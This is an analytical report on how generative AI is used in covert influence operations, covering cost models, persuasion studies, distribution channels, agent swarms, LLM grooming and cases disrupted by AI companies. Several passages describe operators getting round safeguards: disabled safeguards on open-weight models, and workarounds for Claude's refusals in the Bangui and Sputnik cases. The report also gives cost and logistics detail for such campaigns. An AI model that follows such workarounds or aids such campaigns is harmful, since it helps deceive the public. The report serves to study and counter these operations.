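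Using American wages for comparison overstates how much a model saves, since few covert operations pay them. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) collected press reports of pay in Russian operations, which ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour. At those rates the same 200 hours would cost from $282 to $1,906, provided that people who write well in Vietnamese or Swahili would work for that. Some firms also sell articles. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) cites a Chinese service that charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words. It estimates that 300 such articles would cost $4,500 from the service and 30 cents from Google's Gemini.

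That comparison leaves out checking. If a fluent reader spends 15 minutes on each of the hundred versions, at a translator's wage, checking costs $723, about 140 times as much as the text. Musser's model of these costs has the same structure. An operator saves money by using a language model when:

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC\right) < \frac{w}{L}$$

The right side is the cost of a post written by a person, which is the hourly wage *w* divided by the number of posts written per hour, *L*. On the left side, α is how many times faster a person can review a machine's draft than write a post, *IC* is the cost of running the model, and *p* is the share of drafts that are good enough to use. Running the model costs so little that the condition is close to α > 1/*p*. If writing or translating a version takes two hours and checking one takes 15 minutes, α is 8, so the model saves money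 if more than one draft in eight is usable. If half were usable, the operator would have to generate and check two drafts for each one used, and would spend a quarter of what the work costs by hand.

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of plausible values, with human-written posts costing between 6 cents and $1.91 each. On average, using a model saved money once a quarter of its drafts were usable, and a highly reliable model cut the cost of content by up to 70%. In a campaign of ten million posts, a model that produced usable drafts three times in four saved over $3 million. The least certain input is α. Musser used a range of 2 to 10, which matches a few studies of programmers working with AI. An AI company can raise an operator's costs by detecting and banning the operator's accounts, but Musser estimated that this would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign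 if the operator could switch to an open-weight model 90% as good.

Operators also need accounts and websites to publish the text. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) puts the average price of passing the phone check that platforms require for a new account at $0.10 on X and Instagram, $0.89 on Telegram and $1.02 on WhatsApp. Ten accounts in each of 20 languages would therefore cost $20 on X and about $204 on WhatsApp. Some of these purchases fail. The researchers' attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. Hosting one small website per language would add an assumed $10 a month per site.

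| | By hand | With GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Writing five framings | $370 | – |
| Translating them into 19 languages | $5,497 | – |
| Generating 100 versions | – | $5 |
| Checking 100 versions | – | $723 |
| 200 X accounts | $20 | $20 |
| 20 websites for a month | $200 | $200 |
| Total | $6,087 | $948 |

The total falls by about 84%. Most of the remaining cost is wages for people who read the model's output, and the model doesn't lower the price of accounts or websites. The table also leaves out the cost of distribution. A new account has no followers. About ten euros buys 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post, but these make the post look popular without bringing it readers. Musser notes that maintaining a large set of accounts often costs more than producing the content.

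A sixth framing in all 20 languages would cost about $1,173 by hand. With the model, it would cost about $1 for the text and $145 for checking. Operators therefore have a strong incentive to skip the checking, because they could then address a new segment in 20 languages for about $1.

### From GPT-3 to newer models

Cheap AI-generated text is of little use to an operator if readers find it less convincing than what people write. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested whether they do, using GPT-3. They took six short articles that journalists and researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run from Iran or Russia. One argued that the United States had attacked Syria to control an oil-rich region. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples,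 then had it write three new versions.

In December 2021, 8,221 Americans rated their agreement with the articles' main claims. Agreement was 24.4% among people who had read nothing on the subject, 47.4% among those who had read the original propaganda, and 43.5% among those who had read GPT-3's version. Excluding two of GPT-3's 18 articles that failed to make the intended point raised its figure to 45.6%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the figure for the originals.

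The researchers also tried help that a fluent English speaker could give. When they tidied up the examples and stated the main point clearly, agreement was 46.4%. When they also counted only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the originals. This figure is probably too high, because they used the survey results to pick the best articles. A propagandist would have to guess which version would do best, or pay for a survey.

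An untailored article had fairly similar effects on Americans across parties, age groups and other divisions of the sample. The experiment did not test whether tailoring would have made those effects larger.

GPT-3, now several generations old, continued whatever text it received, so the researchers had to show it examples. Current models follow a plain instruction about audience and tone, and they stay coherent over much longer texts. Williams and colleagues measured part of this change by comparing 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. The models wrote news articles, social media profiles, posts and replies for an invented British disinformation campaign, some in a left-wing voice and some in a right-wing one. Then 2,340 people judged whether a human or a machine had written each item.

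Most models released after 2022 passed as human more than half the time. Newer models generally did better, and the two best, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, passed as human more often than the human writers did. When the subject was a Member of Parliament, more than half of the models beat the human writers on at least one type of text. Only two of the 13 did so when the subject was false information about voting in a particular part of London, so local detail was harder for them. Passing as a neighbour is also harder than passing as human, and the participants were not asked whether a writer seemed to live nearby.

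Llama 2 and Gemma refused many requests, more often for right-wing text than for left-wing text. Models that refused also turned down harmless requests about elections. Most of the models complied without any special effort to bypass their safeguards.

### DCWeekly before and after

Both experiments used text that researchers had commissioned. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) could study a real operation because a Russian-linked website, DCWeekly.org, started using a language model partway through its existence. The site posed as a Washington news outlet, with invented journalists and a ready-made professional template that had been purchased. Its operators used it to plant fictional stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false story that President Zelensky had bought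 luxury yachts. Most of the site's other articles were there to make it look like a newspaper.

Until September 2023 the operators copied those articles almost word for word from a few partisan outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state channel RT. On 20 September the wording became original, but the facts, quotations and pictures in each article still matched a story published elsewhere the same day. One of the first new articles ended with a note that GPT-3 had generated it. Other leaked notes contained generated statements that the model had followed instructions on slant. One described an article that "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians". Others contained importance scores for source articles, so the operators apparently used the model to choose stories as well as rewrite them.

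The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after adopting the model. This comparison excludes the two months before the switch, when output had dropped, because including them would have exaggerated the increase.

The model more likely had this effect by giving the operators more articles to work from than by saving writing time, since copying and pasting already takes almost no effort. They could now take a Fox News report that lacked the cynicism they wanted, or a Russian-language article from state media, and rewrite either for conservative American readers. Translating and reframing articles used to require an editor, but the model now did both as part of the copying.

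The site's topics also shifted between June and October 2023. An automatic classifier scored each article from 0 to 1 on whether it mentioned a subject. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while it fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. The rises for guns and crime remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. They also report that a measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, though it reflects how many topics a typical article mixes together, which isn't quite the same as how many the site covered.

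To test persuasion, the researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else inside the operation may have changed at the same time, and that the new mix of topics may have been an accident. Nobody outside knows how many people ran the site or what they spent, so the cost per article can't be calculated from the rise in output. The site's operators used a model to fit many stories to one group of Americans, rather than one story to many groups.

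Other networks have since operated on a larger scale, including a commercial one of about 70 sites described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The operation behind DCWeekly used the same method to build more sites, forming a network that researchers call CopyCop. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted at least 200 new sites that year and found that the operators had moved to open-weight models, but judged that their methods had seen "only marginal improvements".

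### Fast and crude

Unchecked output like the leaked notes on DCWeekly was typical of the operations that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed for Graphika in November 2025. The operations were producing more material, and producing it faster, but much of it had poor grammar, broken text or stiff synthetic presenters. CopyCop's sites ran nearly identical headlines on the same stories, and some headlines and articles still contained the operators' instructions. A network that Graphika named Falsos Amigos used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to republish articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese and other languages. Its summaries were flowery and full of emojis, and some of its pictures still carried the CGTN logo.

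This is consistent with the experiments. Goldstein and colleagues discarded articles that missed the point, and a reader spending 15 minutes on a CopyCop page would have noticed a stray instruction. The models could evidently produce better text than most of these operators published. The reviewed operations also attracted few real readers, judging by public counts of likes and comments, so the operators may not have thought it worth paying someone to edit the text.

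Graphika could only review operations that somebody had caught, and crude ones are easier to catch. A more careful operation might be missing from the sample because its operators checked their work. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of such an operation on a large scale.

More recent figures from X suggest that volume isn't always the aim. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, analyzes thousands of covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts. Between 2024 and 2026, these accounts halved their posting. The typical pro-Russian account went from two languages to six, probably using AI translation, and the share of its original posts with images more than quadrupled. Most of the accounts still got almost no response. The company inferred AI use from these patterns without seeing the operators' tools, and it excluded accounts that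 discuss only another country's politics, which may be the most carefully tailored.

### Register and smaller languages

A translation can have perfect grammar and still get the tone wrong. German has a formal and an informal word for "you", and the choice depends on who is speaking to whom, which the English original does not show. A council that used the informal word when writing to pensioners about the number 14 would sound odd or rude. The flowery summaries from Falsos Amigos have a similar fault, since few people describe a trade agreement to their friends in that style.

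Newer models have reduced such errors, at least in English. In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, an interview published by the McCourt School of Public Policy, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein say that older fake accounts often misused slang, whereas generative AI can imitate a chosen community's language much more convincingly. This is the judgement of two people who have studied many such accounts, not a test result.

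Models have learned from far less text in Swahili or Amharic than in English, and they tend to write those languages less well. It is hard to say how much this matters to an influence operation, because Williams and colleagues tested only English, and the readers in the GPT-3 and DCWeekly experiments were all Americans. CopyCop's operators have posed as fact-checkers in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy did not grade the writing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still says that computers cannot match human translators in most cases, but it does not give results by language.

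Using smaller languages adds little to the price of the text. Models often split them into more tokens per word, but even if all hundred versions needed five times as many output tokens, the bill would rise only from $5.20 to $21.20. Checking the text is harder, because an operator in St Petersburg can easily find someone who reads English, but has to search much harder for a Swahili speaker who knows how people in Mombasa talk about buses and will keep quiet about the job. Having a model translate the text back into Russian would expose a wrong date or fare, but not a phrase that no one in Mombasa would use.

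## How tailored messages reach the people they were written for

A council that writes separate bus announcements for pensioners, shopkeepers and students still has to get each one to the right readers. If it posts all three on its Facebook page, followers may see any of them, and most pensioners probably don't follow the page. An influence operator has the same problem but fewer ways to solve it, because it has to hide its identity and often starts with no followers.

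A channel's delivery of a tailored message can be measured by precision, the share of the people it reaches who belong to the intended segment, and coverage, the share of that segment it reaches. Suppose 20,000 of a town's 100,000 residents are pensioners. If 3,000 people see a poster in an eye clinic, and 2,400 of them are pensioners, precision is 80% and coverage is 12%. If 50,000 people hear the message on local radio, including 10,000 pensioners, coverage rises to 50% but precision falls to 20%, no better than choosing residents at random.

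Public data on influence operations rarely include either number. Platforms and researchers count views and followers, usually without knowing who those people were. It is still possible to compare channels by who chooses the recipients and what limits the audience:

| Channel | Who chooses the recipients | Precision | Main limit on reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid adverts | The operator, using the platform's categories | High | Money and the platform's checks |
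| Fake accounts | The platform's recommendation system | Varies | Few followers, and removal |
| Imitation news sites | Whoever spreads the links | Depends on the links | Few visitors of their own |
| Private messages | The operator, one person at a time | Highest | Few people reply to strangers |
| State broadcasters | The audience, by tuning in | Language or country | People's interest in the station |
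| Chatbots | The user, by asking a question | The topic of the question | Better sources on most topics |

### Paid adverts

Paid advertising lets an operator choose strangers by their traits and reach millions of them. Jones and Dsouza (2026), in *Manufacturing the "Great Replacement"*, documented a covert campaign that has advertised in 30 countries, mostly in Europe, since October 2023. Its adverts promote a racist conspiracy theory in which Qatar is organising the deliberate replacement of Europe's white population with Muslim immigrants. The researchers recorded 533 million exposures. That total combines advert impressions, platforms' reach figures and video views, so a person who saw ten adverts could be counted ten times.

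The campaign paid $1.59 million for 262 million impressions on the 17 pages that a commercial tracker covered, or about $6 per thousand. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) paid about $11 per thousand for its much narrower advert aimed at Pennsylvania's coal miners. The prices come from different years and platforms, but neither would deter a government. The newer campaign used AI for some of its material, including parody songs, but AI doesn't make advertising space cheaper.

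Platforms also block some advertisers. Meta's systems usually stop adverts from Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, before anyone sees them, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026). But Jones and Dsouza archived 1,473 Facebook adverts with a combined recorded reach of 94.7 million, so other covert advertisers evidently get through.

Adverts can also attract followers whom an operator then addresses for free. Operators in France and Spain, probably working for Russian clients, ran patriotic adverts with no political content and later posted political messages to the audience they had gained. The IRA's "Army of Jesus" page had used devotional posts in much the same way. Meta gives these figures for five of the networks it removed:

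| Origin | Target | Spending on adverts | Facebook followers | Instagram followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain | France and seven African countries | $21,400 | 184,200 | 5,400 |
| Russia | Ukraine, Libya and four other countries | $27,600 | 64,600 | – |
| Russia | Hungary | $1,400 | 15,200 | – |
| Russia | France and other Western countries | $6,400 | 200 | 200 |
| Israel | France, Iran and six other countries | $100 | 32,500 | 248,000 |

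Spending explains little of the variation. The network in France and Spain spent about 11 cents per follower, while the Russian one aimed mainly at France spent $16. Many followers may have arrived without seeing an advert. Meta also counts accounts rather than people, and its figures do not show how many followers lived in the target countries.

### Fake accounts and recommendation systems

A fake account reaches strangers mainly through a platform's recommendation system, which ranks posts for each user by how likely that user is to watch, like or reply. The system can do some of an operator's targeting. If veterans reply to a post about hospital waiting times, it will tend to show the post to more veterans. But the system needs some early sign of interest, and a new account has no followers to provide one.

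The commercial Israeli network in the table faked that interest. Its operators ran accounts that posed as local news outlets, religious groups and activists. They then connected an AI company's model to clusters of automated accounts, which posted comments tailored to each post to make it look popular. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts, and judged that the network worked for several clients. The network had gained its large following with almost no advertising, though Meta could not say how much the automated comments had contributed.

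Operators can target people more precisely by joining existing groups, because the members have already sorted themselves by place or interest. The Israeli network posted in local Facebook groups during New York's mayoral campaign. Iranian operators targeting Nigeria and South Africa posted in groups for local activists.

Operators can also add posts to conversations that already have readers. In October 2026, Doppelganger's operators used more than 50 fake personas on X to post about American, Israeli and French politics, according to *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) by Alethea, a firm that tracks online manipulation. More than 1,000 other accounts then spread those posts in replies to politicians, news outlets and sports accounts, producing an estimated 150,000 quote-posts (reposts that display the original) in three days. The original posts drew little authentic engagement, and by 10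 October X's suspensions had left only about 38,000 quote-posts visible. This method also gives operators little control over who sees a message, so a football fan reading replies about a match could come across a complaint about French defence spending.

High total exposure can also come from a small audience seeing the same source repeatedly. During the IRA's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, according to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026).

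### News sites, private messages and broadcasters

An imitation news site can make a story look credible, but it doesn't bring in readers. Doppelganger's posts in October linked to copies of the Israeli site Walla! and the French publications *Le Parisien* and *Le Point*, so the audience for those copies depended on who saw the posts and followed the links. Operators can filter visitors once they arrive. One network connected to Doppelganger did this with geofencing, which changes a page's content according to the visitor's location, but only about 1,300 accounts followed its Facebook pages.

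Careful construction doesn't guarantee an audience either. The Russian network that spent $6,400 on adverts promoted the "International Burke Institute", a fictional think tank with copied academic work and an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. Its operators used AI to invent analysts with portraits, biographies and videos in which they spoke to the camera. OpenAI, which banned ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute, described it as elaborate but found that it seemed to have reached relatively small audiences.

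A private message goes to exactly the person the operator chose. Iranian operators posing as Americans messaged prominent politicians and news outlets to propose joint posts. A Meta spokesperson said in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) that every attempt failed. Public figures receive many such approaches, so these failures are weak evidence of how an ordinary voter would respond.

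State broadcasters can target people by language and country, but not much more precisely. AI mainly helps them produce more content. For example, according to DiResta, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Anthropic's model Claude to produce articles.

### Accounts run by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to software so that it can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. In a September 2026 *New York Times* investigation, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used open-weight Chinese models to build agents for influence campaigns. Their sources, security researchers and anonymous American officials, said that hundreds of agents had opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them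 with false posts about politics and coordinated their messages.

In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from doing this. Because an open-weight model can run on its operator's own computers, no AI company can cut off access. Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. Frenkel and colleagues wrote that the sources described the campaigns as crude.

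One of the companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm that former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded in 2023. Its AI agents ran on DeepSeek's model and commented on Israel's October election, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. An American official said the agents had created thousands of accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of his account, co-founder Maor Sellek said instead that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, that only about 1,000 worked, and that the comments had not boosted engagement much. He denied that the company runs influence campaigns and described the work as "defensive research and testing".

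The posts don't show what IntelEye was doing, since a researcher testing a system and an operator trying to inflame an argument might both post on both sides. Sellek also had a reason to play down the results, although the officials' description of the campaigns as crude fits his account. If his figures are right, buying accounts in bulk costs more than it appears to. An operator who needs 200 working accounts would have to buy 2,000, which would raise the cost of X accounts in the earlier comparison from $20 to $200.

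The Iranian campaign seems to have found more of an audience. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, spread memes and anti-Republican views, and drew nearly 80,000 followers, according to Frenkel and colleagues. In its August report, Meta describes what appears to be the same campaign. It removed 35 accounts with about 79,400 followers, whose personas claimed to live in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. Meta found that AI had generated some of the content but does not mention agents. A small team could run 35 accounts by hand, so the follower count is weak evidence that autonomous agents are good at finding an audience. Meta told Axios that the campaign had "moderate" reach and "meaningful but limited" engagement.

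Meta identified generative AI in every covert influence network that its report covers. It cited the Israeli network's automated comments as part of a shift towards software that writes, adjusts and spreads material with "minimal human intervention per unit of output". Frenkel and colleagues quoted this passage but left out "per unit of output". The omission matters because a person who sets up a system to write 10,000 comments does very little work per comment but still directs the campaign. Meta also wrote that it had not yet seen hostile groups use AI agents "extensively at scale", but its report mainly covers the first half of 2026, and IntelEye's campaign ran over the summer.

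### Swarms that adapt to each community

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI agents could become far better at finding and holding an audience. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt in real time to people and platforms. The agents also need little human oversight and can work on several platforms at once.

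Suppose an operator wants a town to reject a new tram line. One agent joins a parents' group and spends months chatting about schools, while others join a cycling club and a traders' forum. When the tram comes up, the fake parent raises road safety, the fake cyclist mentions wheels catching in the tracks, and the fake trader objects to losing parking. If the complaint about wheels gets the most replies, the other agents start using versions of it. A resident who belongs to two of the groups sees apparently unrelated people reaching the same conclusion.

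Such a swarm would largely solve the delivery problem, because its agents would already be talking to the people each message was for. Schroeder and colleagues are especially concerned about the false impression of agreement, since people often adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think. They also expect swarms to test many versions of a message, perhaps millions, and spread the ones that work.

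The article by Schroeder and colleagues is a policy argument and contains no experiment. It cites earlier research in which language models produced persuasive, tailored text and shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings. It also cites work on infiltration, involving systems that map social networks and win followers in vulnerable communities. It does not describe a swarm that has combined these abilities in a real community. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank, moderate and make money from posts. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay about the article, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst likewise write that they "foresee" such swarms.

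The campaigns in the *New York Times* investigation partly fit the definition, since the agents worked across platforms with little supervision. But the published accounts describe mass posting and commenting, not agents that spent months learning what a community cared about.

### Why more posts may not bring more readers

Critics of such forecasts reply that AI does nothing to increase the amount of attention available. BISI's *AI in State-Directed Influence*, an analysis by a British research institute, calls distribution the critical bottleneck, because cheaper content does not override platforms' algorithms. A simple formula shows where the disagreement lies. The number of times that people in the intended segment see an operation's posts is:

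$$V = N \times s \times v \times q$$

Here *N* is the number of posts, *s* is the share that the platform leaves up, *v* is the average number of views for each remaining post, and *q* is the share of those views that come from the segment. Suppose an operator publishes 1,000 posts, the platform removes none, each gets 100 views, and a fifth of the views come from the segment. The operator gets 20,000 views from the segment. Suppose the operator then uses AI to publish 10,000 posts, but the platform notices the increase and removes three-quarters of them, and the rest get 40 views each. If a fifth of the views still come from the segment, the total is again 20,000.

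AI raises *N* by making text easier to produce. Schroeder and colleagues in effect predict that swarms will also raise the other three, by looking more human, learning what draws a response and joining the right groups.

Platforms still catch many operations. Meta found the networks in its report through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, which it says AI cannot entirely hide. Schroeder and colleagues counter that varied language and posting times could defeat detectors that look for suspiciously similar accounts. Meta can describe only the networks it caught, and it has an interest in presenting its defences as effective, but it concedes that the defenders' advantage is probably not permanent. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that platforms have mixed incentives, because fake activity inflates the engagement figures that bring in revenue, but a platform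 that feels fake could lose its users.

Operators on X have not built ever larger networks, even though text is now easy to produce. Russia and China each had between 5,000 and 11,000 active covert accounts there in 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to Cyber Security News's report on the study by Two Six Technologies. Their operators tended to reuse older accounts instead of having agents create new ones, presumably because an established account is harder to replace than a post. Two Six Technologies also found that the accounts were behaving more like people, which is a small step towards the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues predict, but still well short of them.

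Events can bring operators the attention they lack. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, narratives from Iranian accounts drew an estimated 224 million views, according to *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. They drew about 126,000 engagements, or one for every 1,800 views. Many people were probably already looking for news of the strikes. The view count doesn't show how many different people saw the material, or whether they belonged to the groups Iran hoped to influence.

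### Planted material in chatbots

A chatbot can deliver an operator's material to people the operator never had to find, because they come to the chatbot with questions. The potential audience includes ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 900 million a week in February 2026, according to The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026).

The best-known suspected attempt to exploit this is Pravda, a Russian network of websites that promote the Kremlin's positions. It duplicates articles across hundreds of domains, and its pages are awkward to use and few people visit them. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the network is meant mainly for web crawlers, programs that collect text from the internet, including text for training language models. Researchers call deliberately planting material for models "LLM grooming". Planted text could enter a model's training data and influence its answers until the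 developer trains a new version. A chatbot that searches the web could also find and cite a Pravda page while answering a question, even if the page wasn't in its training data.

Chatbots have referred to Pravda sites, and some Wikipedia articles have cited them as legitimate sources. The Soufan Center writes that language models "occasionally" link to material from influence operations, but it gives no rate. It also describes an analysis in which researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern attributed the Pravda references to "data voids", subjects on which little reliable material exists, rather than to deliberate manipulation of the models. For example, if a user asks whether a village mayor secretly sold the school, the only page a chatbot can find may be the false story itself, whereas it can draw on thousands of reliable articles about a presidential election.

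The design of the Pravda sites is evidence of what their operators wanted, but it doesn't show whether they succeeded. If the data-void explanation is right, planted material mainly affects answers to obscure questions, so relatively few people will see it. Some small audiences could be more exposed, because fewer reliable sources tend to cover local subjects or publish in smaller languages. Even then, the operators could choose which gaps in coverage to fill, but they couldn't control who would ask about those subjects.

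Newer fake articles could reach chatbots in the same way. Google's search index already includes Doppelganger's fabricated stories from October 2026. Alethea warned that chatbots, especially xAI's Grok, might cite them in answers about the elections, but it did not measure whether they had. Meta tries to keep content from known influence operations out of its models' training data. This filter misses operations that no one has identified, and it does not stop a chatbot from finding a planted page when it searches the web.

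## Documented operations that targeted by nation and language

### A French agency's news sites

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, used Anthropic's model Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites aimed at readers on six continents. Each site looked like an independent local newsroom, but Anthropic connected all of them to a single account. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and focused particularly on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC). The text would have cost about $460 at the earlier estimate of $5.20 per hundred versions for a leading model.

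Some of the articles were new, and others were real journalists' stories that Claude had rewritten with a slant for a particular country and readership. The agency rewrote some stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. It also added politics to nonpolitical stories and ran stories in unrelated countries without their original context. If the network had picked up the announcement about the number 14 bus, one site might have published a version praising the government for helping the poor, and another a version complaining about wasted taxes. A third might have published an article telling Brazilians that Europeans could no longer afford cars.

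People at the agency chose the audiences and the slants. Software passed stories to Claude and published the results under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching X account. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated faces, commented on the stories.

On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the DRC's conflict with Rwanda within three minutes of one another, adjusting the tone for each region. The network usually supported the Congolese government. Anthropic suspects that one or more of the agency's customers had a stake in the conflict, but could not identify them and found no evidence that any government was in charge. Only 318 of the sites' articles, fewer than 4%, were about the DRC. The rest may have served other customers or, like most of DCWeekly's articles, been there to make the sites look like newspapers.

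An AI company can see an operator prepare material on its service, but not what happens to the material elsewhere. Anthropic therefore relied on public posts, other companies' data and outside investigators to assess the response to the articles, and found that most drew little visible response. It rated the network Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to rate how far an operation's content spreads beyond its own accounts. Category One is for content confined to one community on one platform.

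Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build a real audience. But most of the fake accounts were created in June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards. So the network had at least four months to find readers, and apparently found few.

### Iranian institutions with a plan for 20 languages

Three Iranian state bodies used Claude more for planning than for producing content. The first, the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, is part of the culture ministry and has attachés abroad. The second, the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province, ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. The third, the Bina Cultural Observatory, belongs to a separate state propaganda organisation. Anthropic banned one account connected with each body.

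Claude drafted manuals, campaign plans, fake personas and lists of people to target. For the ministry, it helped produce a nine-part portfolio of foreign influence projects and a plan for the Supreme Leader's funeral. It also turned official intelligence bulletins into posts for different audiences in Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and a wider plan called for 20 languages.

People still did much of the work. The Mashhad command room ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh, or Catapult, in which dozens of activists across several provinces rewrote the security services' public statements. They published these versions under personas with no visible link to the services, and paid to promote them on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. One of the ministry's users wrote that the attachés' role was "not to be the narrator, but the director". During the 2026 war with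 the United States and Israel, the operators attributed false claims to American research institutions, including Brookings and RAND.

Anthropic rated these operations Category Three because it saw their content on several platforms. In its clearest example, channels aligned with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps passed Persian material to people inside Iran on the Iranian messaging app Eitaa. Anthropic gives no audience figures for any of the foreign languages. The institutions could evidently write in Urdu and Malay, but it is unclear whether speakers of those languages read the results.

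### Russian state media and a radio station in Bangui

Russian state broadcasters already had audiences, so their staff and contractors could use Claude just to produce more content. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users worked as sub-editors, rewriting and trimming copy for outlets including the news agency RIA Novosti, the English-language newsroom of the television channel RT, and Sputnik's services for Moldova, Latin America and Africa.

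The former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, opinion polls and opposition politicians' posts into articles in Russian. Several outlets then ran the same story, so each seemed to confirm the others. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. A contractor turned posts from Telegram channels into Latin American Spanish for Sputnik and a Telegram channel that claimed to be independent. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude to write captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live television. In one of the Russian cases, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings.

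A professional editor supervised or finished much of this work, so Claude mainly helped one person do more of it. Anthropic traced one of the resulting Telegram posts, which had about 2,000 views, and at least one script that went on air. It could not tell how much of the outlets' total output had involved Claude.

The operation in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used a local radio station instead. Anthropic linked the operation's Russian-speaking organiser to Politology, formerly the influence branch of the Wagner Group, a mercenary company associated with Yevgeny Prigozhin. Prigozhin also financed the Internet Research Agency (IRA). Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, reportedly took control of Politology in 2023. The phrase "assistance from the SVR" appears repeatedly in Politology's planning papers, published in IStories' *The Central African Republic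 Supports Trump* (2026).

The organiser chose the topics and the pro-Russian, anti-French talking points. Claude turned them into scripts, posts and briefings that sounded like the work of a Central African journalist, and the station, Radio Lengo Songo, broadcast the material daily on 98.9 FM. The organiser also had Claude draft staff contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", score employees' articles against political criteria and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude objected to the political scoring, the organiser gave the criteria neutral names and continued. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them, so the organiser attributed such claims to anonymous sources instead.

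Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because local news outlets and Telegram channels also carried its material. The station was influential long before this. All Eyes On Wagner (2026), an investigative project that also tipped off Anthropic about this network, reports that Wagner founded and funded the station in 2017. In May 2024, the station published a photograph of a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American charity under a headline about the arrest of an American spy, and the story drew intense coverage in the region's media. That month, Politology budgeted nearly $100,000, part of it for running the station, according to leaked documents that Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, analysed with its partners. The station has dismissed Forbidden Stories' earlier reporting as "false allegations".

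### Imaginary Americans and electricity bills

Operators in China used ChatGPT to join an existing American debate about data centres. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. Its staff wrote prompts in Chinese asking for comments and images in English, which accounts posing as Americans then posted on X. The posts blamed data centres for raising household electricity bills. Some were comic strips about a power grid's capacity auction, which sets what power stations earn for promising to be available. The operators posted links to genuine news reports alongside them.

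The same company's staff posed as immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, to reach Chinese people living abroad. They encouraged a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to criticise American policy on YouTube. They also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying, but it refused to write personal attacks on him. Much of ChatGPT's remaining work was clerical, such as helping to write code for managing accounts, sorting usernames into spreadsheets and polishing reports on how to make fake Facebook users seem trustworthy.

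OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. A second group of Chinese accounts criticised American tariffs and technology policy in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. Its users wrote like people who work with the police, and they asked for cartoons of Donald Trump that left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. Most of the posts got little or no visible response, and OpenAI rated this group Category One.

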